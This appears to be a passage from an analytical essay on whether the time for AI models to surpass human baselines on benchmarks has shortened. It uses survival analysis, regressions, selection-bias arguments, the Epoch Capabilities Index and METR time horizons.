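| 2021–2025 | Video-MMMU 10, ARC-AGI-2 11, GPQA Diamond 13, MMMU 17, MATH 38 | BIG-Bench Hard 9+, OSWorld 20+, GAIA 22+ | 13 | 17 |

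The first two groups have only two benchmarks each, too few for a useful median. The intervals for SQuAD 1.1 and ImageNet differ by more than four years, so almost any typical interval would fit the 2009–2017 group.

For the latest group, the steps are:

| Months after release | At risk | Models pass people | Still below human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| 11 | 6 | 1 | 71% |
| 13 | 5 | 1 | 57% |
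| 17 | 4 | 1 | 43% |
| 38 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The median time to human level is 17 months, when the share of benchmarks still below that level first falls to half or less. BIG-Bench Hard leaves the sample at nine months, before any benchmark reached human level. OSWorld and GAIA leave at 20 and 22 months, so MATH alone determines the last drop in that share.

Including unfinished cases lengthens the median in both later groups by about a third. The newer group's median is still less than half the older group's, so unfinished cases don't explain the difference between these two groups.

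The shortening might, however, be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 9 months to at least 68 for benchmarks released in 2018–2020, and from 10 months to at least 38 for those released since 2021. A log-rank test, which compares the number of crossings in each group with the number expected if both groups had the same survival curve, gives *p* ≈ 0.26. This means that a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference between the groups.

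A single choice can also change the result. Using Vals AI's results for MMMU instead of OpenAI's raises the newer group's median from 17 months to 24. Using the best expert instead of the medium one as MMMU's human baseline raises the median to 38, almost the same as the 39 months for 2018–2020. Counting HellaSwag as finished after 41 months, however, leaves the older group's median at 39, and a later crossing on OSWorld or GAIA would leave the newer group's at 17.

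### The trend with and without MNIST and Switchboard

Grouping by period loses information because a release from 2021 counts the same as one from 2025, so the regression below uses each release year. It assumes that models have a constant monthly chance of overtaking people on a benchmark, and that this chance changes by a fixed percentage with each later release year. The fit uses the probability of a crossing at the observed age for finished benchmarks, and the probability of lasting at least that long for unfinished ones.

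| Sample | Benchmarks | Change in interval per release year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | −7% | −12% to −2% |
| Without MNIST and Switchboard | 17 | −6% | −19% to +8% |
| Without ImageNet as well | 16 | −7% | −27% to +18% |
| Without MNIST, Switchboard or any unfinished case | 13 | −10% | −23% to +4% |

With all 19 benchmarks, the expected interval falls by about 7% per release year, halving roughly every nine years. Removing MNIST and Switchboard hardly changes this estimate but makes it much less certain. Without them, the data are compatible with a rapid shortening, no change or a slow lengthening.

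The last row shows the bias from unfinished cases in real data. Leaving out four benchmarks raises the estimated shortening from 6% to 10% a year.

These intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the benchmarks were independent, but one model can surpass human performance on several at once, as o3 did on GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. They also don't account for disputes over start dates and human baselines.

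### Which benchmarks people remember

Survival analysis can correct for unfinished benchmarks only if they are in the sample. Compilers tend to choose famous tests, and a test often becomes famous because a machine has beaten people on it. Machines had done so on all six benchmarks in the 2021 *Dynabench* figure. Among recent tests, this selection favors short intervals, because a test released in 2024 can be famous for this reason by 2026 only if models beat people on it within about two years.

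A few missing benchmarks would be enough to change the survival results. Adding two benchmarks on which models were still below human level after 24 months would raise the 2021–2025 group's median from 17 months to 38.

Selection can favor long intervals among older tests, because a test that lasted for decades has had more time to become well known than one that researchers solved and abandoned in 1995. In the invented example with lifetimes of two and eight years, four of every five benchmarks in use at a given time are long-lived, so the average lifetime of those in use is 6.8 years rather than five. MNIST and Switchboard may be in the figure partly because they lasted so long. If short-lived tests from the 1990s are missing, the typical interval then was shorter than these two suggest.

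But not every slow test became a standard example. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. A program has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The best entry in the first contest, in 2016, got 58% right. Language models didn't reach about 90%, close to the human score, until 2019, roughly eight years after the proposal. The challenge isn't in the *Dynabench* figure or its update. Adding it to the regression that excludes MNIST and Switchboard would increase the estimated shortening from 6% to 8% a year, so leaving it out understates the trend.

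The challenge also shows that the time to saturation can depend heavily on how problems are grouped into benchmarks. GLUE's WNLI task, on which people kept their largest lead over machines, consists of problems adapted from Winograd schemas. The same kind of problem lasted eight years as a separate challenge but little more than a year as part of GLUE.

Akhtar and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that famous tests saturate faster. After controlling for age, they found no significant association between a benchmark's saturation and its citations, citation growth or number of appearances in developers' reports. But they acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent widely adopted tests, and comparing fairly popular tests can't establish how long obscure ones last.

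### Twelve benchmarks out of hundreds

The usual samples are tiny compared with the number of tests in use. The Benchmarking-Cultures-25 dataset, from *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), contains the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. The *Dynabench* figure and its update cover 12 benchmarks from three decades.

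Most of the 231 benchmarks would be hard to add to a study of intervals. About 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and about 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. A single release gives one date and usually a few scores, which isn't enough to show when the best score crossed a threshold. Someone would have to find later results elsewhere or run newer models on these benchmarks.

GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 are among the few tests that many developers report. Their long records make them convenient for compiling a dataset, but they may not be typical. Baack and colleagues argue that developers use the benchmarks they highlight as "flexible narrative devices" that serve their market position. A developer that picks tests to make its new model look good is likely to prefer those on which scores have just risen, and has little reason to highlight a test on which its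 models have made no progress.

Papers with Code covers far more benchmark datasets, but their popularity is just as uneven. To avoid comparing old datasets with new ones, Ott and colleagues looked separately at those with first results in 2018. The top 22% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 78%. Even among datasets of the same age, a minority supplies most of the results that could be used to calculate time to saturation.

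### The shift from images and speech to text

The famous benchmarks also shifted toward language and code. All but the three oldest benchmarks in the *Dynabench* figure and its update consist of text or code, which doesn't reflect what researchers were using. Ott and colleagues found that 1,100 image benchmarks on Papers with Code had new results in 2020, compared with 432 language benchmarks. They also found that image classification and the labeling of image regions, two of the oldest tasks, still produced new records well into 2021.

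Separating the 15 benchmarks released since 2018 by type gives a surprising result.

| Type of test | Released 2018–2020 | Released 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly text | 9, 14, 20, 39 and 50+ months | 9+, 13, 22+ and 38 months |
| Images, video, screens or colored grids | 61 and 68 months | 10, 11, 17 and 20+ months |

The intervals for visual tests became much shorter, but those for text didn't. The Kaplan–Meier median for text rose from 20 months to 38, though the second figure depends on MATH alone. With two to five benchmarks in each cell, the data only weakly suggest that the difference between the two periods comes from visual tests, while the popular claim relies mostly on text.

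One explanation is that language models were already improving quickly by 2018, whereas general models that could handle images well came later. Another is that ARC-AGI-1 and VCR were unusually difficult for their time. (The type of a test isn't always obvious, either. Models usually receive ARC-AGI's colored grids as numbers, and GAIA includes some questions with images.)

### Harder tests that still fell quickly

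Researchers built many of the newer tests to last by choosing problems that were much harder for the models of the day. So even if recent intervals haven't clearly shortened, models may have improved faster, because saturating a harder test in the same time requires faster improvement.

Models went from solving at most 2% of FrontierMath's problems to solving nearly all of its hardest ones in 22 months. ARC-AGI-2 also saturated quickly, although its designers had built it to challenge reasoning models.

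Such cases show that benchmark designers have had trouble keeping ahead of models. They are better evidence of rapid progress than of shortening intervals, because a harder test can take longer to saturate. FrontierMath, for example, took longer than GLUE.

Low starting scores can also exaggerate how far a benchmark is from saturation at release. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly half the time, at random. If a test builder keeps only the 500 or so questions it got wrong, the model's starting score is 0%. When the same model takes the test again, it scores about 50% without having improved. Real models are more consistent, but this effect probably accounts for some of the early gains on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators removed questions that leading models could answer.

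### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to avoid these problems is to measure the speed of progress without using saturation dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which they first applied to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They estimate a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *a* for each benchmark. In its simplest form, the expected score follows an S-curve:

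expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores near zero on a benchmark far too hard for it and near 100% on one far too easy. A score in between indicates how capable the model is. Because benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, the method can compare old and new models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It uses scores from unfinished benchmarks like any others and needs no human baseline.

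On the S-curve, a benchmark's time to saturation is the rise in capability needed to get from its starting score to the threshold, divided by the speed of progress. If progress becomes twice as fast, this time halves, unless the test builder also doubles the rise needed.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. A benchmark that requires a 14-point rise would last 28 months at the slower rate and 12 months at the faster one. The ratio between these times is 2.3, the same as the ratio between the two survival medians of 39 and 17 months. Those medians are so uncertain that the match is partly luck, but the timing of saturation is also consistent with a speedup from reasoning models. On four of the five finished benchmarks released since 2021,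 models passed people in December 2024 or later.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Its data go back only to December 2021, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. The index therefore can't confirm the best-known part of the trend, the fall from 18 years for MNIST to about one year for GLUE.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up on four measures. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted later results. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted better than a single line. The fourth, from the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no sign of acceleration. WeirdML gives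 models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before the change, so the researchers could easily have missed a break.

It is less clear whether progress keeps accelerating or sped up once. If it sped up once, the time to saturate equally demanding tests should have dropped to a new level and stayed there. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, the author favors the view that each company's progress sped up once. In this account, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025, with roughly constant rates before and after. The author suspects that both speedups came from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

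Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from before September, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval whose upper limit is about 174. The score is therefore at the upper edge of the range expected at a constant rate, though Bogaart and colleagues note that it is only one data point.

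The ECI isn't fully independent of the interval data, because it uses some of the same tests, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. It also depends on which tests Epoch AI includes. Ho and colleagues warn that developers can optimize models for particular benchmarks without making them generally better, which would both raise the index and shorten the intervals.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Most of the tasks involve software.

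Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 through 2025.

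If solving a test requires a horizon eight times as long as the current one, models' horizon must double three times. The test then lasts 21 months if each doubling takes seven months, and about 11 months if each takes 3.6. For a test to last 21 months at the faster rate, its tasks must require a horizon about 57 times as long as the current one.

The doubling time seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which come from only a few attempts or, for some tasks, from estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error doesn't change the trend if it affects all tasks equally, but it could if it grows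 with task length, as it might if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

METR's tasks are also a benchmark, and models nearly saturated it. By March 2026, a year after METR published its first horizons, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval was wide because the set had few very long tasks and models were close to solving all of it. METR has since added longer tasks, so the newest horizons depend partly on different tasks.

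The speed-up may also be limited to tasks whose results a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically, which is harder when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most benchmarks with a known saturation date have answers that are easy to check, so their intervals may be a poor guide to how long a test of judgment would take to saturate.
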